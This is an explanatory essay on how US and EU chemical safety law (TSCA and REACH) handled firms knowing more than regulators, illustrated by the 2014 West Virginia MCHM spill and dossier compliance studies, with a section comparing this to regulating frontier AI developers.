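# How chemical safety law dealt with firms that know more than regulators, and what carries over to AI

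## What chemical makers know that regulators do not

Under chemical safety law, governments decide which industrial chemicals firms may make and sell, and on what conditions. A regulator needs to know what a substance is, how much of it firms make, who comes into contact with it and what it does to living things. The firm that makes the substance usually learns most of this first, and sometimes nobody else ever learns it. Economists call this gap between what the firm knows and what the regulator knows an information asymmetry. The United States and the European Union have tried to narrow it by demanding tests, making data a condition of sale, reviewing claims of secrecy and requiring firms to report bad findings. Lawmakers now face a similar gap with the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and some of their new rules resemble those that chemical regulators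 have used for decades.

### A coal-washing chemical in West Virginia

On 9 January 2014 a storage tank in Charleston, West Virginia, leaked into the Elk River. The federal National Toxicology Program's *West Virginia Chemical Spill* puts the leak at about 10,000 gallons and the number of people who took their water from the river at about 300,000. Most of the liquid was crude MCHM, which coal companies use to separate coal from rock and clay. The water utility told its customers that evening not to use the water. Manuel's *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication* (2014) reports that within two weeks nearly 600 people had gone to emergency departments with symptoms they attributed to the spill, and that hospitals admitted 13 of them.

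Eastman Chemical Company, an American firm, made crude MCHM and knew a good deal about it. In a question-and-answer document from the end of that month, Eastman (2014) listed the product's seven constituents, the largest of which, 4-methylcyclohexanemethanol (MCHM), makes up 68 to 89 per cent of it. The company had produced between 5 and 10 million pounds a year over the previous decade, roughly ten to twenty tanker trucks a month. It knew that the product was used mainly to wash coal and other ores, and to a lesser extent in fuel additives, and it had its own method for measuring the chemical in water. Since 1990 it had also run 18 toxicity tests on the product and its main ingredient, covering short-term risks to workers and risks to the environment, although no law required any. Eastman treated the studies as its property because it had paid for them and did not want competitors to use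 them for free.

Public agencies had much less. West Virginia's health department asked the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) how much of the chemical people could safely drink. According to Manuel, the only information the CDC could find was in Eastman's safety data sheet, which lists a product's hazards and the precautions to take. The sheet's only figure for swallowing was the dose that kills half of the rats that receive it, 825 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The CDC used that figure to work out a limit of one part per million in drinking water. In *Failed TSCA collides with the real world in West Virginia chemical spill*, Denison and McPartland (2014) report that they searched half a dozen government sources for hazard data on MCHM and found none. (Both worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, or EDF, an advocacy group that was campaigning for a stricter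 law.) They could not find the production volume either, because Eastman had declared it confidential.

Eastman and its critics disagree about how much the data sheet left out. Eastman said the sheet included its toxicity results and that the company gave complete copies of the studies to any agency that asked. Denison (2014), in *"Epic fail" in West Virginia chemical spill*, compared the 2005 and 2011 versions and found that neither mentioned a 1990 study in which Eastman dosed rats repeatedly and set a no-effect level of 100 milligrams per kilogram a day. The CDC later cited that study as the basis for its limit. The public first saw it a week after the spill, as a summary with arrows and a three-point scale in place of measurements. Jennifer Sass, a toxicologist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, another environmental group, noted that Eastman used only two male and two female rats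 at each dose and discounted weight changes at the lowest dose. Counting those changes as harm would have cut the CDC's limit by a factor of 40. Settling whether they were harmful required the raw data, and Denison could find no sign that Eastman had released them.

The chemical turned out to be less dangerous than many residents feared. A federal expert group reviewed Eastman's studies and endorsed the limit of one part per million. NTP then ran its own tests on rodents, fish, worms and cells, and concluded that exposure at or below that level was unlikely to have any known health effect. It also found no meaningful change in birthweights. Officials could not have known this in January 2014. Eastman's knowledge was also limited, because the studies it described covered short exposures in an industrial setting, and no one had planned for a town drinking the product.

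### Why the market does not supply the missing tests

Buyers who discover a hidden defect can often discipline the seller by going elsewhere, but they seldom get that chance with a toxic chemical. Cancer may appear decades after exposure, and a patient can rarely trace it to one substance. The person at risk may not be a buyer at all. The people who drank from the river had bought nothing from Eastman. Freedom Industries, which owned the leaking tank, bought crude MCHM because it cleaned coal, and had little reason to pay more for a version with more toxicity data.

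A firm's own decision to test can be put as a small sum. Let *c* be the cost of the test and *q* the chance of a bad result. Let *L* be what a bad result would cost the firm in further tests, restrictions and lost sales, and *G* what a clean result would earn it. Testing pays only if

(1 − *q*)*G* > *c* + *qL*.

If customers do not ask for the result and the regulator lets untested chemicals onto the market, *G* is close to zero. The firm is then better off not testing, even if *c* is small.

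American law gave firms reasons not to test their new chemicals. In the 1970s laboratories began to use the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to a chemical to see whether it damages their DNA, as a quick screen for substances that might cause cancer. *To Test or Not to Test* (Creager 2021), a history of the law, describes the testimony of Michael Gough of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment at a Senate hearing in 1983. He said the simplest test of this kind cost between $1,000 and $2,000, yet only 17 per cent of firms' notices to the government about new chemicals reported any such data. Gough did not think cost was the reason. The legal scholar Kevin Gaynor had offered a better explanation in 1977, that a positive result in a cheap test might be enough for the regulator to order an expensive one. Firms also had to hand over any health data they already had, so it was safer to have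 none. Cost does matter for the longer studies, some of which take more than a year and hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Eastman's 18 voluntary tests show that the incentive is not absolute. A company has its own workers and its customers' workers to think of. But the legal burden of proof seems to change behaviour far more than goodwill does. Drug makers routinely screen for DNA damage because American law makes them demonstrate safety before they sell. Creager cites a comparison in which 7 per cent of marketed drugs tested positive for such damage, against 20 per cent of commercial chemicals. The scientists who reported the difference attributed much of it to early screening, though drugs and solvents also differ in other ways that may explain part of it.

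### The two laws

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) is the main US law on industrial chemicals. President Ford signed it on 11 October 1976, Congress rewrote it in 2016, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers it. It applies to chemicals that firms make, import, process, use or dispose of in the United States, but excludes pesticides, food, drugs, cosmetics, tobacco and nuclear material, among other things. Its policy statement, in the United States Code's *Findings, policy, and intent* (2019), makes manufacturers and processors responsible for developing information about their chemicals' effects. A firm that wants to make a new chemical must send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days ahead, with the chemical's identity, production process, expected volume, uses, likely exposures and any test data the firm has. Chemicals already in commerce needed no such notice,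 and EPA could demand tests on them only after justifying the demand. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts about 62,000 of these chemicals when EPA began its reviews in 1979. MCHM was one, so Eastman never had to file a notice for it. By July 2025 the official list had grown to 86,862 chemicals, of which 42,578 were in active use, according to EPA's *How to Access the TSCA Inventory*. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reported that committees in both houses of Congress had drafted significant amendments to the law, but that no member had introduced either draft by midsummer.

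The European Union took a different approach with REACH, its 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. REACH covers both old and new substances, but not waste or radioactive substances. Any firm that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year must register it by submitting a dossier of data on its properties, uses and risks to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Medicines and food are exempt from registration. Under the principle of "no data, no market", a firm may not sell a substance that requires registration without a dossier.

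### Two ways the information can still fail to arrive

Both laws give regulators far more than they would otherwise have. Two failures have nonetheless followed them around, and both are open to measurement.

Firms may ask a regulator not to disclose confidential business information, such as trade secrets. Some overclaim, asking for secrecy that the legal test does not justify. GAO reported EPA officials' estimate that about 95 per cent of premanufacture notices contained some confidential material. That figure is weak evidence of overclaiming, since a notice about an unreleased product is bound to contain real secrets. A better measure is the share of claims that the regulator rejects or that the firm withdraws when it has to give reasons. The kind of information firms want to hide also matters. EDF's *Decades of Out of Control CBI* found confidentiality claims on more than 20 per cent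 of health and safety studies, which Congress had meant the public to see.

When companies claim confidentiality for too much information, they can harm people even if the regulator has that information. At the time of GAO's review, EPA generally could not share confidential material with state agencies, some of which wanted toxicity data for their emergency plans.

The other failure is that a submission reaches the regulator without the test results needed to judge the risk. Where a law has no fixed list of tests, the simplest measure of this failure is the share of submissions that include any health or safety results. EPA put that share at about 15 per cent for premanufacture notices. Where a law does have such a list, as REACH does, one can count the dossiers in which the regulator finds required endpoints (single properties, such as toxicity to reproduction) missing or badly supported.

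In the late 1990s, EPA and the chemical industry's trade association found that more than 90 per cent of high-production chemicals lacked publicly available health data. As Creager observes, no one could easily tell whether firms had never done the studies or had done them and withheld them. The remedies differ, because disclosure helps only if the studies exist.

### The same problem in frontier AI

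A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws usually identify such models by the computing power used to train them. The companies that train them, called developers, are in roughly the position Eastman was in. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, count only a handful of these private companies. A developer holds the model, the record of how it was trained and the results of its evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. It also employs many of the people who understand those results. The leading developers have stronger models that they have not released, so a regulator may not know what to ask about. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, base their advice to policymakers on the assumptions that developers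 are best placed to improve safety practices, that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and that regulators are short of both expertise and information. They say that a different style of regulation might be better if these assumptions proved wrong. Buhl and colleagues add that regulators must still build the capacity to review safety evidence. Receiving documents would not be enough, much as Eastman's summaries did not settle what its rats had shown.

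How far the comparison holds is debatable. The 2020 blog post *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* proposed that firms register certain AI systems, with standard test documentation, on the model of REACH. The post presented the idea as a thought experiment and acknowledged that AI applications may differ too much in their data for firms to share it as chemical makers do. Chemical regulators also have internationally agreed test methods that specify even the number of animals and the choice of doses, while Schuett and colleagues described many AI safety practices as still nascent. And a developer can change a model from one week to the next, whereas a molecule stays the same after sale. AI regulators do have one advantage, because outsiders can test a released model directly and in far less time than a rat study takes. They lose that advantage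 when a developer keeps a model to itself.

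## American law: the regulator must justify each demand for tests

Eastman tested crude MCHM voluntarily. If it had refused, EPA could have compelled testing only through section 4 of TSCA. Until 2016, that section required the agency to justify testing for each chemical before any firm had to run a test.

### The findings behind a test rule

Section 4 of the U.S. Congress's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976) gave EPA two possible grounds for requiring tests. On the hazard ground, the agency had to find that making, using or disposing of a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. On the exposure ground, it had to find that firms made the chemical in substantial quantities, and that a substantial amount reached the environment or that people had significant or substantial contact with it. One ground was enough. In either case EPA also had to find that existing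 data were too thin to determine or predict the chemical's effects, and that testing was necessary to fill the gap. EPA's *TSCA Chemical Testing Policy* lists the same findings, which combine as follows:

(hazard or exposure) and insufficient data and testing necessary.

EPA then had to issue its demand as a formal regulation, called a test rule. It took written comments on a proposal, heard anyone who wanted to speak, kept a transcript and published its findings with the final text. The rule had to name the tests and set a deadline, and EPA had to consider the cost of each test method and whether laboratories had the capacity to do the work. Firms that made the same chemical could share one study and split the cost. They could also challenge the rule in a federal appeals court, which required "substantial evidence" for the findings, a stricter standard than courts apply to most agency decisions.

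The hazard ground was circular. Let *e* stand for the strength of the evidence that a chemical is harmful. EPA needed *e* to reach some floor *f* before it could find that a risk might be unreasonable. It also needed *e* to stay below the level *s* at which existing data would settle the question without a test. A test rule on this ground was possible only where

*f* ≤ *e* < *s*.

A chemical that nobody had studied had an *e* close to zero, so it fell below the floor even though it most needed a test. Denison called this a "classic Catch-22" in 2009, in a passage that Liebler reproduces in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. James Jones, who led EPA's chemicals office, told a House hearing in 2015 that the agency wants data because it does not know, "but you need to know something before you compel it". *Brief of Environmental Defense Fund and National Wildlife Federation as Amici Curiae* (Liskow,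 Parts and Murphy, 2023) quotes that testimony in support of EPA in a lawsuit over a later test order.

The courts required less evidence than these complaints suggest. In 1988 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a test rule for 2-ethylhexanoic acid against the chemical industry's objections. According to the summary in ELR's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1988), the judges held that EPA needed a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspecting an unreasonable risk. The agency could infer that people came into contact with the chemical even when some direct evidence pointed the other way, and a brief exposure could be enough, but EPA could not rely on a mere hunch. It could therefore order tests with much less than proof of harm, but it still had to assemble evidence that would hold up in court for each chemical.

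The exposure ground required no evidence of toxicity, but it required facts that EPA also lacked. Officials told GAO that they needed to know how many workers and consumers came into contact with a chemical, by what route, in what amounts and for how long, and how much of it escaped into air, water or land. To make firms hand over the exposure data they had, EPA had to write a separate regulation under section 8, which could take months or years, before it could start on the test rule.

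### What section 4 produced

EPA completed no test rules in the law's first seven years. Congress had set up a committee of eight federal officials to name priority chemicals, up to 50 at a time, and EPA had a year to begin a rule for each one or publish its reasons for not doing so. The agency instead negotiated voluntary testing agreements with manufacturers. In 1984 a federal court in New York held that these could not replace the procedure in the law. EPA responded in 1986 with enforceable consent agreements, which firms signed after negotiations open to the public. Testing under these agreements usually began within a year, and by 2005 they covered about 60 chemicals. But EPA could use them only when firms agreed, and its lawyers conceded that their legal basis was "not free from doubt".

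The EPA took between two and ten years to issue a test rule. In 1994 its officials estimated that issuing one cost between $68,500 and $234,000, in the range of what a firm might pay for one of the longer animal studies.

GAO's 2005 audit found that EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when the agency began its reviews, or about three in every thousand. This figure slightly understates the effect of section 4, because EPA had formally decided against testing about 250 other chemicals, and for some of those the data had arrived after the agency had started the process. Counting all 250 or so, plus the consent agreements, would still leave the total below 1 per cent.

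Both sides of the later debate agree that the old procedure failed, but they count the rules it produced differently. Liskow and colleagues count fewer than one a year on average. Bergeson and Engler (2026), in *TSCA Chemical Safety*, count 130 in more than 30 years and call the process "lengthy and contentious". Both practise at a Washington law firm that advises chemical companies.

### Ninety days for a new chemical

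Section 5 covered new chemicals. A firm in the 1990s that had invented a solvent for cleaning circuit boards, but had not tested it, could submit its premanufacture notice without any toxicity data, because section 5 contained no duty to test. Congress could have required a license, as it did for drugs and pesticides, but it required only a notice. As a result, the law professor Applegate (2008) writes in *Synthesizing TSCA and REACH*, "EPA must take what it is given".

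The 90 days begin when the notice arrives. EPA announces it publicly within five working days, usually naming only the solvent's general chemical class. Its scientists search the literature and the agency's files on related chemicals, then estimate how toxic the solvent is, how much will escape and who will come into contact with it. According to GAO, only about a fifth of notices went on to a detailed review. If the solvent looks worrying, EPA has until day 45 to propose an order that limits or forbids production until better information arrives. To do so, it must find that the information it has is insufficient, and also that either the solvent may present an unreasonable risk or volume and exposure will be substantial. This is nearly the same test as in section 4. If the firm files objections within 30 days, the order does not take effect and EPA must ask a federal judge for an injunction.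 EPA can extend the review by up to 90 days for good cause. If EPA does nothing, the firm may start production when the period ends.

The firm's forecasts do not bind it after that. It can make ten times the volume in its notice, or sell the solvent for household use, without telling EPA. To prevent this, the agency has to issue a significant new use rule, which requires firms to file again before they change the use. By 2005 it had done so for about 570 of the 32,000 new chemicals firms had submitted.

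Reviews still had some effect. GAO counted action to reduce risk on more than 3,500 of the 32,000, or about one in nine. EPA had issued orders on more than 1,200 of these, requiring workplace controls, or toxicity tests once production reached a certain volume. Firms had withdrawn more than 1,600 notices, sometimes after EPA said it planned controls or wanted tests. An official explained that a firm unsure of its market might doubt it would earn back the cost of testing. A request for data could therefore lead a firm to drop a marginal product, even though section 5 gave EPA no power to demand the data outright.

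### Predicting toxicity from similar molecules

Since most notices contained no test data, EPA estimated toxicity from the structure of the molecule, a method called structure-activity analysis or the nearest-analogue approach. For the circuit-board solvent, EPA would look for already-tested chemicals with a similar structure and assume that the solvent would affect the body or the environment in much the same way. It used computer models to estimate physical properties, such as how the chemical would behave in water. EPA also kept a list of chemical families that had caused problems before, and marked new members of those families for possible testing or controls.

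The method depends on similar molecules behaving similarly, which they often do. But methanol differs from ethanol by only one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, and it can blind a person in an amount that would be a modest drink of ethanol. The method also fails when nobody has tested a closely related chemical. GAO found this a particular weakness for general health effects, which depend on many processes in the body at once.

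Checks of the predictions against real tests gave mixed results. In 1993 EPA and the European Union compared EPA's predictions with test data that firms had submitted in Europe. EPA was good at identifying substances that break down slowly but poor at identifying those that break down readily, partly because its model estimated whether a substance would eventually degrade, while the European test measured how fast. In 2001 PPG Industries, a coatings manufacturer, ran a similar comparison for polymers. The models predicted toxicity to rainbow trout very well but were wrong about the growth of algae in about a quarter of cases. EPA told GAO that its models were more likely to flag a harmless chemical than to miss a dangerous one. It based this claim on limited studies and had not validated the models as a whole for regulatory use.

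More test results would have improved the models, but the results EPA received under the law were unrepresentative. A firm had to report evidence of substantial risk. If its tests showed an existing chemical to be harmless, it generally had no duty to submit them, although officials told GAO that such results would help. The models therefore had too few examples of safe molecules from which to learn how they differ from dangerous ones.

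### The High Production Volume Challenge

By the late 1990s, EPA and the industry had both found that even the most common chemicals mostly lacked public health data. EPA's 1998 review covered 2,863 chemicals that firms made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year, and checked six basic endpoints that governments had agreed were necessary for a first screening. It found no data on any of the six for 43 per cent of the chemicals, data on only some for 50 per cent, and a full set for 7 per cent. Europe was not much better off, since a European Commission study cited by Applegate found a full basic set for 14 per cent of high-volume chemicals and no data for 21 per cent.

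EPA could not write 2,000 or more test rules, so that year it launched the High Production Volume (HPV) Challenge with the industry and environmental groups. Firms volunteered to sponsor chemicals and provide a basic set of information on each, using existing studies, new tests or models that predict a chemical's properties.

The programme covered about 2,800 chemicals, and by 2005 no firm had agreed to provide data for some 300 of them. In testimony a year later, GAO put the number at more than 200. On these figures, firms agreed to provide data for roughly 2,500 chemicals in seven years, many times the number that section 4 had reached in a quarter of a century. But EPA had drawn up the list from 1990 production, so it missed chemicals that became common later. Officials also told GAO that the only practical way to deal with chemicals nobody would sponsor was compulsory testing, which meant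 going back to section 4.

It was also unclear what EPA could do with the results. In 2005 it had not adopted a method for deciding which chemicals to examine further, and GAO could not tell whether the data would be sufficient to judge their risks. To restrict a chemical, EPA would still have had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1991 an appeals court struck down most of its asbestos ban for not meeting these requirements, although the agency had reviewed more than 100 studies of the health risks. Bergeson and Engler, who usually argue the industry's side, cite Denison's 2007 EDF report on the programme, *High Hopes, Low Marks*, as a good summary of the advocates' frustration over missing data.

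### What Congress changed in 2016

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act became law on 22 June 2016 with support from both parties. The industry also wanted reform, because several states had begun to write their own chemical laws and companies preferred a single national system.

The act let EPA require tests without first making a rule. The agency can now order named firms to test a chemical because it needs the data to evaluate the chemical's risk, even if it has not found that the chemical may present a risk. It must still have a basis for the order, and Bergeson and Engler add that the information must not already be reasonably available and that suitable test methods must exist. Under the amended text in EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 4*, a finding that a chemical may present a risk remains one of the other grounds for requiring tests.

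For new chemicals, the act ended approval by silence. EPA must now reach one of three conclusions on every premanufacture notice and publish its reasons:

- The chemical presents an unreasonable risk.
- The information is insufficient, and the chemical may present an unreasonable risk or will involve substantial volume or exposure.
- The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk.

Only the last conclusion lets a chemical through without restrictions. The act did not create a duty to test before filing, so a firm can still submit a notice with no toxicity data. Before 2016, a chemical with missing data could go on sale if EPA ran out of time or lacked grounds to block it, but now the lack of data can be enough to hold it back.

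Congress also gave EPA the power to charge firms fees, which lawmakers had to renew by 30 September 2026.

### Test orders in court

EPA took almost five years to use its new power. In January 2021 it ordered tests on nine chemicals whose risks it was already evaluating, and in March 2022 it issued further orders for eight of them. In June 2022 it issued the first of 24 planned orders for PFAS, a family of very persistent industrial chemicals, and two more in 2023. Firms soon challenged the test orders in court.

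The first ruling concerned 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a solvent used to make plastics and petrochemicals. In March 2022 EPA ordered seven companies to study its effects on bird reproduction. Liskow and colleagues argued that existing data showed that the chemical was toxic to birds but not whether birds would be exposed to dangerous amounts of it. The Vinyl Institute, which represented the companies, said that EPA had not justified the study. In the view of Liskow and colleagues, this amounted to making EPA determine the risk before it could ask for data on it, the same circular requirement that Congress had tried to remove.

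On 5 July 2024 a unanimous panel of the Washington appeals court threw out the order. E&E News' *DC Circuit tosses EPA chemical test orders* notes that presidents of both parties had appointed the judges. Judge Henderson (2024), writing for the court, concluded that EPA had not provided substantial evidence that the test was necessary. The court also refused to consider reasons that EPA had kept out of the public record. Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA's Chemical Test Authority* (2024) reports that the court sent the order back so that the agency could publish the analyses that Congress required. JD Supra's *Court Vacates TSCA Section 4 Test Order* (2024) quotes the judges describing their review as "heightened".

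The companies won on narrow grounds. EPA can still order tests, and it can avoid this particular mistake by publishing its full reasoning at the start. But although Congress had removed the requirements for a rulemaking and a hazard finding, it left the strict standard of review in place, and that standard has much of the same effect. EPA still has to justify each test, and now it must do so before issuing the order.

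Bergeson and Engler say that industry largely prevailed in the lawsuits over test orders, which they blame on haste and an agency that was not equipped to run a testing programme. In one of the lawsuits, over a PFAS order, EPA reported in August 2025 that it considered the order satisfied and would not require more testing. They also describe a problem with the deadline for suing. A firm has 60 days from the date of an order to go to court, but the real dispute, such as whether an existing study already answers EPA's question, may take many months to emerge, so firms sue early to protect themselves. Bergeson and Engler suggest that EPA negotiate more of its testing, and they would let firms sue within 60 days of the decision they actually dispute. Changing the deadline this way seems sensible whichever side one takes, since early lawsuits also tie up EPA's lawyers.

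### Slower reviews, and who pays for missing data

Industry complains mainly that EPA takes too long to review new chemicals. According to Bergeson and Engler, EPA decided on more than 700 premanufacture notices a year before 2016, but averaged only 185 a year from 2017 to 2024. The average review has lasted more than 500 days, although the law allows at most 180. EPA now restricts 85 per cent of new chemicals, up from about 24 per cent. Bergeson and Engler argue that firms respond by launching new products in Europe, or by continuing to use older and sometimes worse chemicals, which need no new approval.

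These figures come from lawyers for the industry, but others have found fault with the programme too. EPA's Inspector General reported in 2023 that the programme's staff lacked complete guidance for making consistent decisions, and GAO found in January 2025 that the programme did not follow most key practices for managing its own performance. Some of the delay therefore seems to come from poor management as well as from the law. Applegate, who wanted a stronger law, shared the industry's worry about old chemicals, warning in 2008 that regulating only new chemicals strictly would favour older, more dangerous ones. Chemicals already in use made up more than 99 per cent of the total by volume.

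Delay might still have been useful if it had encouraged firms to test, since holding up untested chemicals can raise *G*, the gain from a clean result. Bergeson and Engler say that this has mostly not happened. In their account, EPA restricts every new chemical unless the data show low hazard, however much data the firm submits, and gives no weight to approval in Europe. If they are right, a firm with good data on a moderately hazardous chemical waits in the same queue as a firm with none. *G* would then be high only for the safest products, and the 2016 reform would have penalized firms for submitting little data without otherwise rewarding them for submitting more.

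Environmental groups think EPA still lets some chemicals through too easily. In August 2026, two of them asked a federal appeals court to review EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*).

The record on older chemicals gives the critics more evidence. By spring 2026 EPA had finished risk evaluations for only 15 of them and issued final restrictions on five. All five restrictions were in litigation. On 15 September a federal appeals court in the South struck down the one on methylene chloride, a paint-stripping solvent, along with the finding of risk behind it. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, reads the judgment as requiring a strong record for every action under the law. That makes test data more valuable to EPA, two years after the bird case made the data harder to order.

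### The fight in Congress

The fee deadline gave both sides a chance to reopen the law, and House and Senate committees held hearings on their drafts early in 2026. Bergeson and Engler had hoped for clearer definitions, especially of "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk and of the "reasonably foreseen" uses that EPA must consider. They complain that EPA can stretch these terms to cover almost any conceivable use. Health advocates saw the drafts as a retreat. In August more than 30 scientists and health professionals wrote to the Senate committee that a weaker law would endanger children, according to *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026), a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

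Congress postponed the wider amendments and extended the fee power to 11 December in a stopgap spending law, which President Trump signed on 2 September 2026. Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, attributes the postponement to the approaching midterm elections. The Democrats then won control of both chambers, starting in January 2027. Aidala (2026), writing on 12 November in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees, because they bring in money, but would probably leave the rest of the law alone.

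## European law: no data, no market

Under TSCA, EPA must justify each test before ordering it. REACH instead lists in advance the data required for a substance, and a firm that wants to leave out a test has to explain why. ECHA can require the data without evidence that the substance may be harmful or that many people come into contact with it.

### What a firm has to submit

How much data a firm must submit depends on its yearly tonnage. REACH has four tonnage bands, and each higher band adds to the requirements of those below it.

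| Tonnes a year, per firm | Main data added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical and chemical properties; skin and eye effects; a bacterial mutation test; a single-dose toxicity test; short-term tests on water fleas and algae; how readily the substance breaks down |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day repeated-dose study; a screening test for effects on reproduction; further mutation tests; a short-term fish test; a report on how to use the substance safely |
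| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day repeated-dose study; a study of effects on unborn young; long-term tests on aquatic animals; build-up in living tissue |
| 1,000 and over | A full reproduction study; a second animal species for the study of unborn young; in some cases a cancer study |

Tonnage is a crude guide to how many people a substance reaches. A firm may keep thousands of tonnes inside sealed equipment, while a few tonnes in a household spray can reach many homes. But every firm knows its own tonnage, and an inspector can check the figure against its books. EPA's exposure ground had no such simple trigger.

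Eastman made roughly 2,300 to 4,500 tonnes of its product a year, which would have put it in the top band. To sell that much in Europe, the company would have needed a 90-day study in rats and studies of effects on fertility and unborn young, or a written reason for each one it left out. The tests it ran voluntarily covered short exposures.

Firms had until 2010 to register the old substances (those already on the market) that they made in the largest volumes, along with some especially hazardous ones. The deadline was 2013 for old substances above 100 tonnes and 2018 for the rest. In the smallest volume band, an old substance that shows no warning signs needs only physical and chemical data.

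Before starting the long animal studies that the two upper bands require, a firm must send ECHA a testing proposal and wait for permission, so that nobody repeats an animal study unnecessarily. A dossier can therefore be lawful before one of its most important studies has been done.

### One dossier for many firms

Firms that sell the same substance register it together. One firm, the lead registrant, submits the hazard data, and the others join the registration and pay a share of the cost. Sharing a study saves them money and avoids repeating animal tests. A firm may submit some data separately if, for example, joining would force it to reveal business secrets.

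Sharing also helps the regulator, because one check of the common data covers every firm that relies on it. According to ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH Progress Report 2013* (2014), the agency had checked about 5 per cent of the high-tonnage dossiers from the 2010 deadline, and those checks covered 35 per cent of the substances.

Some firms used the rules on omitting tests to avoid paying their share for existing studies. ECHA noticed companies that had registered alone and given reasons for omitting several expensive toxicity studies, even though the joint registration for the same substance already contained reliable results. It took decisions in 24 such cases. In 17, the firm then joined the other registrants, and in the other seven it improved its own dossier.

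### The completeness check

When a dossier arrives, software checks that every required entry contains a study summary, a testing proposal or a reason for leaving the test out. ECHA normally has three weeks for this, and a firm that hears no objection may go ahead. Article 20 of REACH keeps the agency from judging the quality of the data at this stage. In 2016 ECHA added a manual check of some entries that software checks poorly, such as the description of the substance and the reasons for omitting tests.

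A registration number therefore shows that the firm filled in its dossier. It is not an approval, and it does not mean that anyone at ECHA has read the studies and found them good enough. Speed was a good reason for this design, because the agency received nearly 20,000 registrations that counted towards the 2010 deadline alone. But ECHA checks quality only later, in compliance checks that cover some of the dossiers.

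### Read-across and waivers

REACH allows a new animal test only as a last resort, after a firm has considered other ways of covering an endpoint, known as adaptations. One is read-across, which uses results from a similar substance. Ethyl acetate, a common solvent in nail varnish remover, is a good candidate for this because the body quickly splits it into ethanol and acetic acid, and toxicologists know a great deal about both. A firm can also estimate an endpoint with a computer model of the kind EPA uses, or combine several weaker studies.

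A waiver is a firm's justification for omitting a test. If bacteria quickly break down a substance, the firm may omit the test of whether water breaks it down. A firm may also omit some studies of effects on reproduction if it already treats the substance as causing cancer by damaging DNA and controls it accordingly. A good waiver spares animals and saves money without depriving the regulator of information it needs.

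ECHA's report for 2013 sets out what the agency expects from firms that use these options. A firm that uses read-across has to show that the two substances are likely to have similar toxic effects, preferably with a table comparing their results. A firm that uses a model has to explain why the model is valid and how it applied the model to the substance. In either case, the result should deserve about as much confidence as the test it replaces.

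The completeness software does not assess whether a firm has met these standards. It accepts both "similar to substance B" and twenty pages of measurements, because either one fills the entry. A weak argument also takes less work to write than a strong one. As methanol and ethanol show, a plausible comparison can be badly wrong, and a firm that has not tested its substance may not know that it has made such a mistake. Read-across and waivers can leave a gap that nobody notices, including the firm, until a toxicologist reads the argument.

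### What the German studies found

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) carried out the largest outside review of the dossiers on behalf of the German Environment Agency. The review, *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015), started with 1,932 dossiers from lead registrants and firms that had registered alone. These covered old substances that firms made or imported at 1,000 tonnes or more a year. The reviewers could evaluate 1,814 of them.

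The team compared each dossier with the legal requirements on eight endpoints, using a fixed decision tree for each. Three concerned human health: damage to genes, the effects of repeated doses, and harm to reproduction and development. The other five concerned the environment, including toxicity to wildlife and buildup in living tissue. The team classed each endpoint as compliant, non-compliant, covered by a testing proposal, or "complex", which meant the screening could not settle it.

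Only one of the 1,814 dossiers passed on every endpoint. The screeners classed 1,043, or 58 per cent, as non-compliant because at least one endpoint clearly fell short. They could not decide on the remaining 770, or 42 per cent. Most of the non-compliant dossiers fell short on only one or two endpoints. Often, firms had tested a material that did not match the substance they registered, or had submitted a study that did not follow the proper test guideline.

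The single pass is a poor measure of how much data was missing, because a dossier failed if any one of its eight endpoints did, and stayed undecided if any one was too complicated to judge quickly. If each endpoint had an 80 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others, only 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent, of dossiers would pass on all eight. The screening was also bound to leave many endpoints undecided, because firms often relied on read-across or a waiver, which rest on scientific arguments that cannot be assessed with a decision tree.

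BfR's staff then re-examined those arguments in the second part of *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017). They compared the arguments with set criteria in a formal check and looked more closely at some of them in a refined check. The formal check covered 6,923 endpoints and roughly 14,000 waivers and adaptations, about two for each endpoint.

Reproductive toxicity went through the formal check in 1,133 dossiers, and mutagenicity in only 653. A full reproduction study takes many animals and a lot of money, while a basic mutation test uses bacteria, so the difference could reflect firms avoiding expensive studies or trying to spare animals, as the law requires. The environmental endpoints weaken the cost explanation, because breakdown without living things, which is fairly cheap to test, came up 1,029 times, compared with 533 for breakdown by living things.

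After all three rounds, between 19 and 56 per cent of the datasets were adequate, depending on the endpoint. Between 12 and 61 per cent lacked essential information or needed amendment. Another 12 to 61 per cent remained undecided, because the data would have taken too long to assess or lay outside the project. Averaged over the eight endpoints, BfR put about a third of the datasets in each category.

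The institute later examined another 2,053 dossiers, for substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Of the endpoint checks, 45 per cent met the requirements, 24 per cent fell short and 31 per cent remained undecided. These dossiers did better even though they came from smaller producers, perhaps because the law requires fewer of the long studies in this band.
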